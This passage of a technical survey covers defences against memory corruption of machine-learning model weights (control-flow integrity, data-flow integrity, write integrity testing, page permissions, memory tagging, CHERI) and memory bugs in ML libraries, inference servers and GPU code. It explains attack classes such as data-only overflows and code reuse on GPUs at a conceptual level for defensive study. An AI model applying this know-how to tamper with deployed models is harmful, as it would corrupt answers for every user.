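| Control Flow Guard | indirect calls | 2.3% | Burow and colleagues |

The 2005 figures come from older benchmarks and an older processor, and they include returns, so they don't show directly how much the technique improved. The slowdown also varies with the program. Clang 3.9 slowed povray, a graphics program that makes many indirect calls, by 8.9%, while programs with few such calls hardly slowed. Matrix arithmetic on a CPU should also slow very little, since it consists mostly of long loops.

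### Support in processors

Processor makers have since built some of these checks into hardware. *CVA6-CFI* (2026) describes the two parts of Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET). The first is a shadow stack in write-protected memory, where the processor saves each return address. The processor raises an exception if a return does not match the saved address. The second, indirect branch tracking, requires every indirect call or jump to land on a marker instruction. Arm's branch target identification works similarly.

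The markers allow only a coarse policy. Intel has one kind of marker for the whole program and Arm has three, so the hardware cannot distinguish the weight loader from a decoder if both start with the same marker. Becker and colleagues conclude that hardware checks on calls are not inherently more secure than software checks.

Arm offers pointer authentication to protect return addresses. The processor fills the unused upper bits of a 64-bit pointer with a short code computed from the return address. Before the function returns, the processor checks that the code still matches, so an attacker who changes the address also needs the right code for the new address.

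Arm programs can also use a shadow stack in software, but they have to protect its memory. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) tested protecting it with memory tagging, a hardware feature that puts small matching tags on pieces of memory and the pointers to them. The protected shadow stack added 2.3% to 2.8% to the running time of SPEC CPU2006, about the same as an existing scheme based on pointer authentication, so tagging brought no clear advantage.

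### How widely it is in use

CFI is now a standard feature of major operating systems. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Control-flow integrity*, Android has used Clang CFI for some applications since 2017, and Apple introduced pointer authentication on the iPhone's A12 chip in 2018. Windows supported Intel's shadow stack by March 2020, and Ubuntu began compiling its programs with support for Intel's scheme in April 2020.

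Coverage is uneven, though. Becker and colleagues examined over 77,000 files from 33 Android system images and found that, depending on the CFI variant, up to 94% of programs and 93% of libraries had no protection. On two Windows builds, only 2.63% of files were unprotected. They also found that Android's coverage was no longer growing. In *Twenty years later*, Houy and Bartel (2024) reported rising adoption overall across Android, Ubuntu and Debian. A blog post, *Paper Notes* (2025), objects that their detection tool recognises only Clang's CFI on 64-bit Arm, so its results provide little information about other schemes.

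Every Android program that Becker and colleagues examined relied on at least one unprotected library. Clang can check calls between libraries, but it allows any indirect call into a library that has no CFI information. An attacker who corrupts a function pointer in protected code can therefore point it at the unprotected library. The same weakness would affect a model server that loads mathematics libraries, image decoders and plug-ins from many publishers, unless all of them were built with CFI.

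Compatibility is a major reason for the gaps. Existing C programs often call a function through a pointer of a slightly different type, which works in practice, but strict CFI treats it as an attack. Plug-ins cause similar problems because the compiler cannot see all permitted destinations in advance. *CFIghter* (Houy, Kreyssig and Bartel, 2025) automates the repairs by running a project's tests, finding legitimate calls that CFI blocks, and relaxing the policy only there. In util-linux, a large collection of system programs, it repaired 95.8% of these false alarms and kept strict checks at over 89% of indirect calls. A false alarm that the tests never trigger would still crash the program in use.

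CFI stops some real attacks. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity*, rebuilt four vulnerable programs with Clang CFI and ran public exploits or demonstrations against them. CFI blocked two buffer overflows, one in the administration tool sudo and one in the speech synthesiser eSpeak NG, because both corrupted function pointers. It did not stop the other two attacks, a use of freed memory and a confusion between data types, because they crashed the program without making a call that CFI forbids.

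### Doing harm on permitted paths

The main objection to CFI is that an attacker may not need to leave the control-flow graph. Carlini and colleagues examined an ideal policy, stricter than any real tool can compute. It permits a transfer only if some ordinary run of the program makes it. They called their method control-flow bending, because the attacker steers the program along permitted edges in an order or with data that its programmers never intended.

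An attack can work despite CFI because ordinary programs contain powerful functions. For example, a copying function writes to whatever address its arguments specify. CFI checks that the program may call the function at that point, but not whether the destination address makes sense.

Carlini and colleagues studied nginx, Apache, smbclient, Wireshark, Xpdf and the MySQL client. They checked by hand that every transfer in their attacks also occurred in normal use, rather than building the ideal policy. They assumed an attacker who could write to memory at one moment, and found ways to run arbitrary code in all six programs without a shadow stack and in three of them with a shadow stack.

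That assumption does not always hold. In Apache, CFI made the flaw the researchers examined useless because the attacker never gained control of memory. The researchers could not reproduce the public exploits for Xpdf and MySQL, so it remains unclear whether those flaws give an attacker enough control.

The result for nginx, a widely used web server, is the most relevant to model servers. With ideal CFI and a shadow stack, an attacker could no longer launch other programs, because the processes that handle requests have no permitted path to the code that launches them. But a real flaw in nginx still let the attacker write any value to any address in the process. If a process with such a flaw also held a model in writable memory, the attacker could change the model's weights.

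### Narrower targets and more context

One response is to shrink the set of permitted targets, which defeats some attacks. Counterfeit object-oriented programming, for example, uses fake objects to string together whole C++ functions. According to Becker and colleagues, it works against Control Flow Guard and the hardware markers but not against type-based schemes such as Clang's.

The number of targets a policy removes can be misleading. In a tiny test program with its libraries, a coarse policy removed 99.06% of the possible destinations but left 19,611. Carlini and colleagues needed only five code fragments among them to run arbitrary code. Software design also limits how far the sets of allowed targets can shrink. Burow and colleagues describe how support for plug-ins forces the analysis to merge these sets, which an attack called Control Jujutsu exploits. Even a perfectly precise analysis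 would only produce the ideal policy, which control-flow bending already bypasses.

Another response is to check how execution reached the current point, known as its context. A shadow stack does this for returns. PathArmor, one of the systems Burow and colleagues survey, uses a processor feature that records the 16 most recent indirect transfers. It checks this record before the program makes a request to the operating system. This can catch an attacker who tries to open a file or start a program, but overwriting weights in the process's own memory requires no such request, so it would not trigger the check.

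Carlini and colleagues find that CFI with a shadow stack still forces attackers to tailor each attack to one application and limits them to the system calls that the application can make. They recommend combining CFI with protection for the data passed to powerful functions.

### What an oversized image can still do

In the CPU version of the image server, an overflow can reach the weights in several ways. If it replaces a return address to start a chain of code fragments that rewrites the model, a shadow stack stops the server at the first mismatched return. If it points the decode pointer at the weight loader, a fine-grained policy stops the server. Both defenses protect the weights, but the server stays down until someone restarts it, and an attacker can then send the same image again.

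The overflow might instead change the destination address that the server is about to pass to its copying function. The server then calls the function from the usual place, as it does for every image, and the function returns correctly, but it has copied the pixels over the model's weights. Neither the labels nor the shadow stack detects this.

If an input image overflows its buffer and overwrites the weights, this is a data-only attack, and even the most fine-grained control-flow policy combined with a shadow stack does not prevent it. Stopping it requires restricting which code may write the weights or checking where their values came from.

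## Data-flow integrity and memory permissions since 2006: limiting who can change a value

*Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2005) used known memory bugs in FTP, SSH, Telnet and web servers to build data-only attacks. Each attack gave as much control over the server as the usual attack on the same bug. These results contradicted what most researchers believed when control-flow integrity appeared that same year, which was that attacks on data alone were rare against real software.

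One target was WU-FTPD, a widely used FTP server that kept the logged-in user's ID number in memory. For certain operations, the server briefly took on administrator rights, then used the stored number to return to the user's own rights. Chen and colleagues used a memory bug to change that number to the administrator's. The server still ran its usual instructions but kept its administrator rights, so an ordinary user could replace any file on the machine.

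Chen and colleagues list four kinds of data worth attacking: configuration, user identity records, user input that changes after the program has checked it, and values that determine a yes-or-no decision. A model's weights are most like configuration, which a server loads at the start, reads constantly and rarely changes. An image waiting in memory is user input.

Data-only attacks can also make a program carry out a computation of the attacker's choosing while its control flow stays within the permitted graph. *Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) describes how an attacker can do this by corrupting the addresses used by short stretches of the program's normal code that add, copy or load values, and using a loop to keep running them. In nine programs, Hu and colleagues found 7,518 usable stretches, of which 1,273 were reachable through publicly known bugs. Eight of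 the nine programs contained the pieces for arbitrary computation, and in two they confirmed that an attacker could chain the pieces together. One of their finished attacks made read-only pages writable, which matters for the defences below.

Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues (2019), in *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks*, distinguish data-oriented programming from direct data manipulation. Tampering with a model doesn't require the more elaborate data-oriented programming. An oversized image that overflows into the weights, for example, manipulates them directly. Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues concluded that defences against both kinds of attack were inadequate, and Chong (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*.

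### Recording the last writer

Castro, Costa and Harris, in *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (2006), proposed a defence that covers data as well as jumps. The method has three steps:

1. Before the program runs, the compiler gives each writing instruction a number. For each reading instruction *r*, it computes the set *S<sub>r</sub>* of writers whose values *r* may receive.
2. Whenever an instruction writes to an address *a*, the program records that instruction's number in a table entry *T*[*a*].
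3. Before *r* reads from *a*, the program checks that the recorded number is allowed, and stops if it is not:

$$T[a] \in S_r$$

In the CPU version of the image server, let the image-copying code be writer 1 and the weight loader be writer 2. The matrix multiplication that classifies images reads weights, and only the loader should have written them, so its set is {2}. One weight then goes through these stages:

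| Event | Value in memory | Last writer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader stores the weight | 0.31 | 2 | – |
| Matrix multiplication reads it | 0.31 | 2 | allowed |
| Oversized image overflows | pixel data | 1 | the write succeeds |
| Matrix multiplication reads it | pixel data | 1 | refused, server stops |

Data-flow integrity doesn't prevent the overflow from overwriting the original weight, so the server has to load the model again. But it checks the value before the multiplication uses it, so no user receives an answer computed from the pixel data.

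The loader and the image code may both call the same library function to copy bytes. Castro and colleagues replace that function with a wrapper, a small function that stands in for it, so that the caller is recorded as the writer instead of the shared library function. The caller passes its own number to the wrapper, which records that number for every byte copied.

An attacker who could edit the table could make any value look legitimate, so the program also checks that no write changes the table. Code pages are read-only. The table also has entries for return addresses and function pointers, so the same checks catch most attempts to divert execution. Where the analysis is too imprecise to protect a function pointer, Castro and colleagues suggest adding control-flow integrity.

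In tests, the system stopped all 18 artificial attacks and all four attacks on real server programs. Two of the attacks on real programs changed only data. One altered the setting that specifies where a web server finds the programs it may run, and the other altered the SSH variable that records whether a user has logged in.

### Tampering that passes the check

An error from the system always means that the program has a bug. But the system can miss attacks (false negatives), because the compiler permits too many writers when it can't tell where a pointer leads. The same imprecision loosens control-flow policies.

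Model servers are prone to this. Suppose one allocation routine supplies memory for both images and weights, and the analysis treats all of that memory as one object. The compiler then cannot rule out that the image code writes weights, so the set for the matrix multiplication grows from {2} to {1, 2}, and the check passes when the overflow leaves a 1 in the table.

The 2006 prototype also does not distinguish between the fields of a structure or the elements of an array. If a programmer puts the image buffer and some weights in one structure, the prototype does not detect an overflow from one into the other.

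Libraries without source code leave a different gap. The system can mark their writes as coming from an unknown writer, but it then has to skip the check on any memory the program shares with them, or it would stop correct programs. A server that passes its weights to a closed-source mathematics library would lose protection for those weights unless a programmer writes a wrapper that checks the whole array before each call.

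Even with a perfect analysis, data-flow integrity checks only which instruction wrote a value. If an attacker tricks the loader into reading a different model file, every weight still carries the loader's number, 2, and passes the check.

### The cost of checking reads

Castro and colleagues measured nine SPEC CPU2000 programs on a Pentium 4. The full system made them 104% slower on average. A reduced version, which checks return addresses, function pointers and some local variables, made them 43% slower but would leave weights unchecked. In a web server, the full system had almost no effect at low load but cut peak throughput by 23%.

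Most of the overhead came from the table. Recording a writer took 3.6 times as long as checking a read, but the programs did 4 to 25 times as many checks as recordings. The overhead is likely to be worse for a model in use, because the server writes each weight once and reads it for every request.

The table holds a two-byte number for each four-byte word, so it adds about 50% to memory use. A 14-gigabyte model would need a seven-gigabyte table, and a wrapper that checked every weight before use would have to read the whole table too. Large language models on CPUs are often limited by how fast they can read their weights, so these extra reads alone could plausibly slow them by up to 50%, though this is only an estimate.

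### Checking writes instead

Write integrity testing, or WIT, checks writes to memory instead of reads (Akritidis, Cadar and colleagues, 2008, *Preventing memory error exploits with WIT*). It gives each object in memory a colour, and gives each write instruction the same colour as the objects it may change. Before a write, the program compares the instruction's colour with the object's and stops if they differ.

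If the image buffer has colour 3 and the weights have colour 4, the image-copying code has colour 3, so it cannot write a weight. Unlike data-flow integrity, WIT stops the server before the model is altered.

WIT assigns colours using the same kind of pointer analysis, so they have the same imprecision. If the analysis cannot distinguish the image buffer from the weights, both get the same colour. WIT also puts an eight-byte guard between objects, in a colour that no checked instruction may write. An overflow that proceeds byte by byte hits the guard even if the objects on both sides share a colour. A corrupted pointer that points directly into the weights bypasses the guard, and only a difference in colour would stop it.

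Akritidis and colleagues also measured how often objects share colours. In the compression program bzip2, 88% of write instructions could reach only one object, even in the worst case. Programs that allocate many objects while running did worse. The guards also depend on the program requesting memory separately for each object. If a server requests one large block and does its own division of that block between images and weights, WIT places no guard between them.

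On 18 benchmark programs from the SPEC CPU2000 and Olden collections, WIT increased running time by 7% on average and 25% at most. Its table takes one byte for every eight bytes of memory, or 1.75 gigabytes for the 14-gigabyte model. Its overhead is much lower than that of data-flow integrity, mainly because it does not check reads. When Akritidis and colleagues checked reads as well, the overhead could more than triple.

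Code-pointer integrity, described by Kuznetsov, Szekeres and colleagues in *Code-Pointer Integrity* (2014), protects a narrower set of values: function pointers, return addresses and any pointers that lead to them. It keeps these in a separate region of memory accessible only to checked instructions. In the SPEC CPU2006 benchmarks, only 6.5% of pointer operations needed protection. The average overhead was 2.9% for C programs and 8.4% for C and C++ programs together.

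Weights are ordinary numbers, so they stay in unprotected memory, and Kuznetsov and colleagues do not aim to stop data-only attacks. Programmers can mark other types of data as sensitive, such as the structure in which the FreeBSD operating system stores user IDs. However, the method is fast because it does not protect most data, and marking all the weights would add checks to a large share of the program's memory accesses. LLVM includes one part of the system, SafeStack, which separates return addresses from buffers on the stack but does not protect weights either.

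| Method | What the program checks | Average extra running time | Extra memory | Protects weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-flow integrity, 2006 | who last wrote each value it reads | 104% (SPEC CPU2000) | about 50% | yes, when they are next read |
| Write integrity testing, 2008 | whether each write may change its target | 10% (SPEC CPU2000), 4% (Olden) | about 13% | yes, before they change |
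| Code-pointer integrity, 2014 | use of code pointers and pointers to them | 2.9% (C), 8.4% (C and C++) (SPEC CPU2006) | – | no |

The overheads are relative to the same programs without the protection. The 2006 and 2008 measurements used different processors and only some of the same SPEC programs, but a tenfold difference in overhead is too large for those differences to explain.

### Page permissions and protection keys

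Processors can also block writes themselves, without extra instructions before each access. The simplest way is for the server to have the operating system mark the weights' pages read-only in the page table after loading the model. Any later write through that mapping, by any part of the process, causes a fault before anything changes. Reads take no extra time. A page is usually four kilobytes, so the 14-gigabyte model fills about 3.4 million of them. The weights must not share a page with data that changes.

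The server can also make the pages writable again with a system call, which an attacker may be able to trigger. In the attack by Hu and colleagues on read-only pages, the program changed the permissions without leaving its control-flow graph. Page permissions therefore need a second measure that blocks such calls. *FreePart* (Ahad, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a process can make. Machine learning frameworks need to change permissions while they load their libraries, so FreePart runs each framework function once and then forbids further changes.

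Protection keys make it faster to switch write access on and off. On Intel and AMD processors, each page can carry one of 16 keys, and each thread has a register that sets which keys' pages it can read or write. The server could put all its weights under one key and deny every thread write access to those pages. To install a new model, the loader's thread changes its own register, writes the weights and changes the register back. Threads that are decoding images at the time still cannot write to the weights.

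Changing the protection-key register takes tens of processor cycles and no system call, but any code in the process can do it. An attacker who diverts execution to an instruction that changes the register can unlock the weights. Control-flow integrity can keep execution away from that instruction except on the loader's permitted path. A defense must also block the system calls that reassign keys or change page permissions. Intel server processors have had protection keys since 2017, and AMD added them later.

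### Memory tagging and capabilities

Pages are too coarse to separate two small buffers. Arm's memory tagging gives each 16 bytes a four-bit tag, and the processor reports an error if the pointer's tag does not match. An allocator can give neighbouring buffers different tags, so an image that overflows into adjacent weights always causes a mismatch. A stray pointer to a random address has about a one in 16 chance of matching, and an attacker who learns the right tag can pass the check. Tags also don't distinguish reading from writing, so code with a valid pointer for reading the weights can use it to change them.

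In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026), Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues tested tagging on six database systems, using a commercially available Ampere server. Tagging added about 10% to running time. Databases differ from model servers, but both are large C and C++ programs that keep valuable data in memory for long periods.

Memory tagging is easy to adopt. According to *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025), an operator can set an environment variable to turn it on for memory from the standard Linux allocator. Enabling it in the hardware adds a small overhead even for programs that do not use it, because the chip has to preserve the tags as data moves through memory. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* found that on Ampere chips, Linux also incurred tagging overhead on all of the kernel's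 own memory operations. The paper traced this to an ambiguous passage in Arm's specification, so the problem looks fixable.

CHERI, a processor design from SRI International and the University of Cambridge, replaces pointers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the limits of the memory it may access, and its permissions. A hidden bit marks it as valid, and the processor clears that bit if a program overwrites the capability with ordinary data. Programs can derive new capabilities only by narrowing existing ones. After loading the model, the server could give the classification code a read-only capability that covers exactly the weights, and no bug in that code could widen it.

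The remaining risk is a capability that still permits writing, such as the one the loader used. If the server keeps that capability, any faulty code that can reach it can change the weights, so the server should discard it after loading.

On Morello, Arm's research processor for CHERI, Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured overheads of 20% to 60% for databases and found that adapting the programs took considerable work. Capabilities are twice as long as ordinary pointers, so fewer fit in the processor's cache, and programs that follow many pointers slow down the most. A model's weights are long arrays of numbers with few pointers, and copying blocks of memory was not notably slower on Morello. A model's arithmetic may therefore slow down less than a database does, but this is an inference from database tests.

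| Mechanism | Unit protected | What undoes the protection | Published cost | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page permissions | a page, usually 4 KB | a system call that makes the page writable | 3.68% for FreePart, including its separate processes | nearly all server processors |
| Protection keys | groups of pages, 16 keys | an instruction that any code in the process can run | tens of cycles per switch | recent Intel and AMD processors |
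| Arm memory tagging | 16 bytes | a guessed or leaked tag | about 10% on databases | commercial Arm servers and some phones |
| CHERI capabilities | a range of bytes chosen by the program | a leftover capability that permits writing | 20–60% on databases | research hardware for servers |

Ordinary x86 servers do not have memory tagging yet. Meignan--Masson and colleagues mention an upcoming x86 version called ChkTag.

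### When each part of a model must be writable

The best mechanism for a piece of model data depends largely on how often the program has to change it.

During inference, when a trained model is used to produce answers, the server writes the weights once as it loads the model and can then keep them read-only until it replaces the model. Page permissions suit this pattern well because they don't slow reads, and each change of model needs only a few system calls. The server should block system calls that could make the weights writable again, or load each updated model in a new process so that the old process never needs to change its weights.

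Training changes the weights at every step, so they can't stay read-only throughout. For most of each step, though, the program only reads them to compute the changes, which the optimiser then applies in a shorter phase. With protection keys, the program could make the weights writable only for the optimiser's thread and only during that phase. The two register changes this requires would take a negligible part of a step that lasts many milliseconds. Data-flow integrity would also work in principle, with the loader and the optimiser as the permitted writers, but its overhead would apply to every read.

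An input image must be writable while the server receives, decodes and resizes it. After that, nothing should change it until the model has produced an answer. The server can make it read-only for this short time if the image has its own pages, but this would mean changing their permissions for every request. Tagging suits small inputs better because it can separate one user's image from another's without giving each a whole page.

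**Activations** are the intermediate results that each layer of a model passes to the next. The program overwrites them constantly and often reuses the same memory for several layers, so there is little time when they could be made read-only. WIT or tagging can stop unrelated code from writing there, but neither would detect a layer's own code writing a wrong value to the correct buffer.

**Attention caches.** A language model stores results from the earlier part of a text to avoid recomputing them for each new word. This cache grows as the model writes, but the older entries normally stay the same. A server could make each memory page read-only once it was full, but this would require frequent permission changes. Otherwise the cache needs the same protection as activations. One reason to protect the weights first is that a changed weight affects every user, while a changed cache entry usually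 affects one conversation.

Making the weights read-only does not protect the pointer that the program uses to find them. The program usually keeps this pointer in a small structure along with the array's size and number format. If that structure is writable, an attacker can redirect the pointer to an image buffer full of numbers of their own choosing. The classification code then reads those numbers as weights, although the real weights have not changed. The server should therefore make the structure read-only too, as well as the table that turns the model's numerical output into labels such as "cat" and "bicycle".

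Data-flow integrity is more practical where the structure has to stay writable, because checking the pointer once before a matrix multiplication takes far less time than checking millions of weights. Castro and colleagues allow a program to check only selected reads, as long as it still checks return addresses and function pointers. Combined with read-only pages, this would protect both the weights and the pointer the program uses to find them.

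### Systems that apply these ideas to models

FreePart is the closest to a working example for ordinary machine learning programs. Ahad and colleagues examined 56 popular programs that use data processing frameworks and found that all of them load data, process it, and then display or store the results. Later stages read what earlier ones produced but do not change it. FreePart therefore runs the framework's loading, processing, displaying and storing functions in four separate processes, with the main program in a fifth. When the program moves to a new stage, FreePart makes the variables from the previous stage read-only.

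The main example in the FreePart paper is a program that marks multiple-choice exams from scanned answer sheets. A student submits an image that exploits a bug in the image-reading function of OpenCV, a computer vision library. The bug changes the stored coordinates of the answer boxes, so the program misreads everyone's answers. This is a data-only attack, much like the one on the image server. With FreePart, the image-reading function runs in a separate process and cannot reach the coordinates, which are also read-only by the time it runs.

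Ahad and colleagues tested FreePart on 23 applications that use OpenCV, Caffe, PyTorch or TensorFlow. It stopped every attack they built from 18 real vulnerabilities and added 3.68% to the running time. Finer divisions added more overhead. Putting every function of the exam program in its own process would have required 203 transfers and 355 megabytes of copying for one 1.7-megabyte image.

FreePart has limits that matter for weights. It recognises common data structures in the frameworks it supports, but programmers have to specify the location and size of any they define themselves. It is not designed to stop attacks that exploit bugs in the main program. All the processing functions share one process, so an attacker who exploits a bug in one of them can reach any writable data that the others keep there.

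The security company Thistle documents a design specifically for protecting models on small devices. A model file stays encrypted until a protected part of the processor decrypts it. The kernel then keeps the decrypted model in its own memory and lets only a signed inference program read it, through a read-only mapping. This protects both the model's secrecy and its integrity. The inference program never has a writable copy unless its own code makes one. However, the documentation labels its code example as hypothetical usage, so it is weak evidence that anyone runs models this way.

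*GuardNN* (2020) describes an accelerator, a chip made for neural networks, that handles weights differently during inference and training. The chip encrypts data in external memory and stores a short code with it to detect changes. Each encrypted block also depends on a version number, which stops an attacker from putting back old data. Fetching these numbers from memory would slow the chip down, so GuardNN uses one constant version number for all weights during inference, when they do not change. During training, it keeps a counter on the chip and raises it each time the weights change. This kind of protection is good at detecting changes made from outside the chip, but a faulty write by the chip's own program is harder to catch because the chip normally encrypts it and gives it a valid code like any other write.

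FreePart's read-only pages and Thistle's read-only mapping both apply to memory that the CPU's page tables control. When a server copies its weights to a GPU, the copy does not inherit those permissions.

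## Memory bugs in machine learning software, from host libraries to the GPU

The defences described so far slow software down, use extra memory or require extra programming, so they are worthwhile only if machine learning software contains bugs that let an outsider write to memory. Researchers first looked for such bugs in the CPU code around models, where good tools for finding them already existed.

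### Early studies of learning libraries

Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, looked for bugs that make a learning program give wrong answers without crashing. They used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find crashes. Fuzzing does not normally detect wrong answers, so they added code that crashed the program whenever its answer changed. After 10.1 million alterations of a portrait photograph, the fuzzer produced a valid picture in which OpenCV no longer found a face. This was a fault in how OpenCV drew the picture, not a memory error.

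Stevens and colleagues found seven bugs, and the most relevant here is in Malheur, a tool that sorts reports on malicious software into families. Malheur keeps the reports in memory as a table of numbers. A corrupted archive could make it write outside the archive's own entries and change other people's, which altered how Malheur grouped files the attacker had never touched. This attack tampers with inputs without diverting a jump. However, the researchers demonstrated it with address randomisation turned off. That protection loads the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses each time it starts. With it on, an attacker would probably need a second bug that leaks addresses.

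Three of the seven bugs received CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue, because they could crash a program or let an attacker run code. The bugs that only skewed results, including the one in Malheur, received none, and maintainers marked many of them "won't fix". Counts of published flaws may therefore leave out some of the bugs that matter most for tampering.

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined the packages that three frameworks depend on. Caffe alone relied on more than 130 libraries. The study lists 15 flaws with CVE numbers, 11 of them in OpenCV. In one of these, OpenCV read the number of colours from a BMP image and, without checking it, copied that many colours into a buffer with room for 256. Xiao and colleagues used a malformed image to take over a sample classifier built on Caffe and open a remote command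 line on the machine.

They also described two quieter attacks, in which a memory error overwrites the classification result or makes the program skip part of the model, but they demonstrated only the takeover. An attacker with a command line could probably have changed the weights too, though they reported no such test.

### Fuzzing TensorFlow and PyTorch

The frameworks' own code has bugs too. A framework offers each operation, such as a convolution, as a Python function, but C or C++ code performs the operation. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) fed unusual arguments directly to 1,159 of these low-level implementations in TensorFlow and PyTorch, and 184 crashed. For 135 of the crashes, it automatically generated a short Python program that caused the same crash through the framework's Python interface. As a result, developers fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities and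 assigned 39 CVE numbers.

Few of the crashes could have changed a weight. Christou and colleagues sorted the 135 reproducible ones by cause:

| Cause of the crash | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Program stopped itself, or arithmetic error | 60 | 16 |
| Use of an empty pointer | 18 | 10 |
| Read from the wrong place | 6 | 16 |
| Write to the wrong place | 2 | 3 |
| Crash in GPU code, not analysed | 0 | 4 |

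An attacker could use the bugs in the first two rows mostly to shut a service down. Wrong reads can expose the contents of memory. Only the five wrong writes could plausibly have altered a model. The four GPU crashes remain unclassified because the analysis tool did not work on GPU code.

Five is probably an undercount. The fuzzer detected only crashes, so it would have missed an overflow that silently wrote into a neighbouring buffer, which is the kind that matters most for weights. It also stopped testing an operation after the first crash, so a harmless bug could have hidden a worse one.

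However, the tool could choose every argument to an operation, while a remote user usually controls only the contents of an image or a piece of text. How much a remote user controls depends on the application. Christou and colleagues mention that IBM listed TensorFlow memory errors as exploitable through specially crafted requests in Watson Discovery, an IBM product that uses TensorFlow.

### Inference servers and model files

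Disclosures in 2025 and 2026 concern inference servers, the programs that load a model and answer requests with it. An outsider can reach a memory error in these servers much more directly.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds write in vLLM, a widely used server for language models. Besides ordinary text, vLLM accepted prompt embeddings, which are prompts already converted into the numbers a model works with. A user could send these in a compact format that stores only the nonzero numbers and their positions. PyTorch had a check for invalid data in this format, but version 2.8.0 turned it off by default, so vLLM could write outside its buffer while unpacking the numbers. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates the flaw important partly because an attacker could reach it over the network without logging in. The attacker could use it to crash the server and possibly to run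 code. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164*, vLLM 0.11.1 fixed the flaw.

Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, had a similar problem. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains how an attacker could combine three flaws to turn a small information leak into full control of the server. It lists model theft and manipulated answers among the possible consequences. One of the three flaws is an out-of-bounds write, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) lists "data tampering" as a possible result. According to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*, the attacker did not need to log in, and NVIDIA patched more than a dozen Triton flaws at the same time.

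Both records are rated "Exploitation: none", but this is weak reassurance because the Triton rating dates from the day its record appeared and the vLLM rating from a few days after disclosure.

Attackers can also exploit memory bugs through model files. The program llama.cpp runs language models stored in a format called GGUF. A GGUF file lists the sizes of its arrays, and llama.cpp multiplies these numbers to work out how much memory to reserve. If the product is too large for the variable that holds it, the value wraps around to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it.

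GCVE's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records a flaw of this kind from July 2025. The fix missed some places in the same source file, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes how a malicious model file could bypass it and write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's choosing past the end of a buffer. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes another wraparound, disclosed later in March 2026, that could make the program calculate a size of four megabytes for an array that the file declared to be exabytes long. oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported more parser flaws in May.

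A malicious model file can supply bad weights, and these parser bugs also let an attacker use it to trigger an overflow that can corrupt anything else in the process's memory. Either attack requires the victim to load the file.

The flaw closest to the image server's problem appeared in August 2026. llama.cpp can save a conversation's attention cache to disk and reload it later, but a malformed saved cache could make the program write past its buffer. NVD's *CVE-2026-43629* lists "model weight corruption" and running the attacker's code as possible results. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) credits two researchers at the security company Cyera with the discovery. The attacker must be able to write to the directory where the server keeps saved caches, which an ordinary remote user normally cannot do.

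None of these disclosures reports that anyone changed a deployed model's weights, but several describe enough access to do it. An attacker who can run code in the server process can change weights in host memory directly. If the weights are on a GPU, the attacker can use the driver to copy new values over them, the same way the server loads a model, even if the GPU code has no bugs.

### Why GPU code looked safer in 2016

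Researchers began studying memory errors on GPUs at about the same time as those in learning libraries, and the results were more reassuring. Guo and colleagues describe two studies from 2016, one by Andrea Miele and one by Bang Di and colleagues. Both found that buffers on NVIDIA GPUs could overflow, and Miele could divert a GPU program by overwriting a function pointer. But return-oriented programming looked impractical because the GPUs kept return addresses in an unknown location instead of on the stack. The studies also concluded that a GPU could not run data as code, because code and data seemed to have separate address spaces.

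In 2021, Park and colleagues showed that models were vulnerable even on these older GPUs. They manipulated GPU memory to make predictions from the frameworks TensorFlow, CNTK and Caffe no better than random guesses. They also found that programs could overwrite code pages, but still believed that attackers could not reach return addresses and that data pages were not executable.

Guo and colleagues repeated the investigation on GPUs from Volta onwards, for which NVIDIA had redesigned the instruction set. On these GPUs, some functions store their return addresses on the stack, where an overflow can overwrite them. One thread can also access another thread's local memory, although the programming model treats it as private. Together with executable data pages, these properties made possible both attacks that the 2016 studies had dismissed.

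Attackers who reuse existing code have less to work with on a GPU than on a CPU. NVIDIA's mathematics libraries are so heavily optimised that their functions almost never put a return address on the stack. But every CUDA program also loads some driver library code onto the GPU, and Guo and colleagues found 52 usable fragments in that code, including seven that could corrupt memory. They judged the 52 fragments too few for arbitrary computation.

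Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025) came to a different conclusion about the same kind of code in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*. On a small workstation GPU with newer software, they found 278 fragments and a way to use others that previous work had rejected, which together were enough for arbitrary computation. They assumed that the GPU could not execute data, so that their attack would still work if NVIDIA added that protection. Like Guo and colleagues, they assumed that the GPU code contained a memory error that user input could trigger.

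### Protections that GPUs lack

Basic protections that CPU servers have had for years are missing or weak on the GPUs in these studies:

| Protection | What the researchers found on NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|
| Data pages that cannot run as code | No setting for this in the page table |
| Code pages that programs cannot change | A read-only setting exists, but the driver leaves it off |
| Address randomisation | No effect on virtual GPUs; elsewhere the driver library still has a fixed address |
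| Stack canaries | Missing from some vulnerable functions |

A stack canary is a secret value stored next to a function's return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, which the function checks before returning. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that NVIDIA had not adopted canaries. By 2025 its compiler could insert them, but Roels and colleagues found the implementation weaker than on CPUs. When a check fails on the GPU, the host process keeps running, and the canary keeps the same value until that process restarts, so an attacker may be able to guess repeatedly. Control-flow integrity for GPU programs would be a stronger protection.

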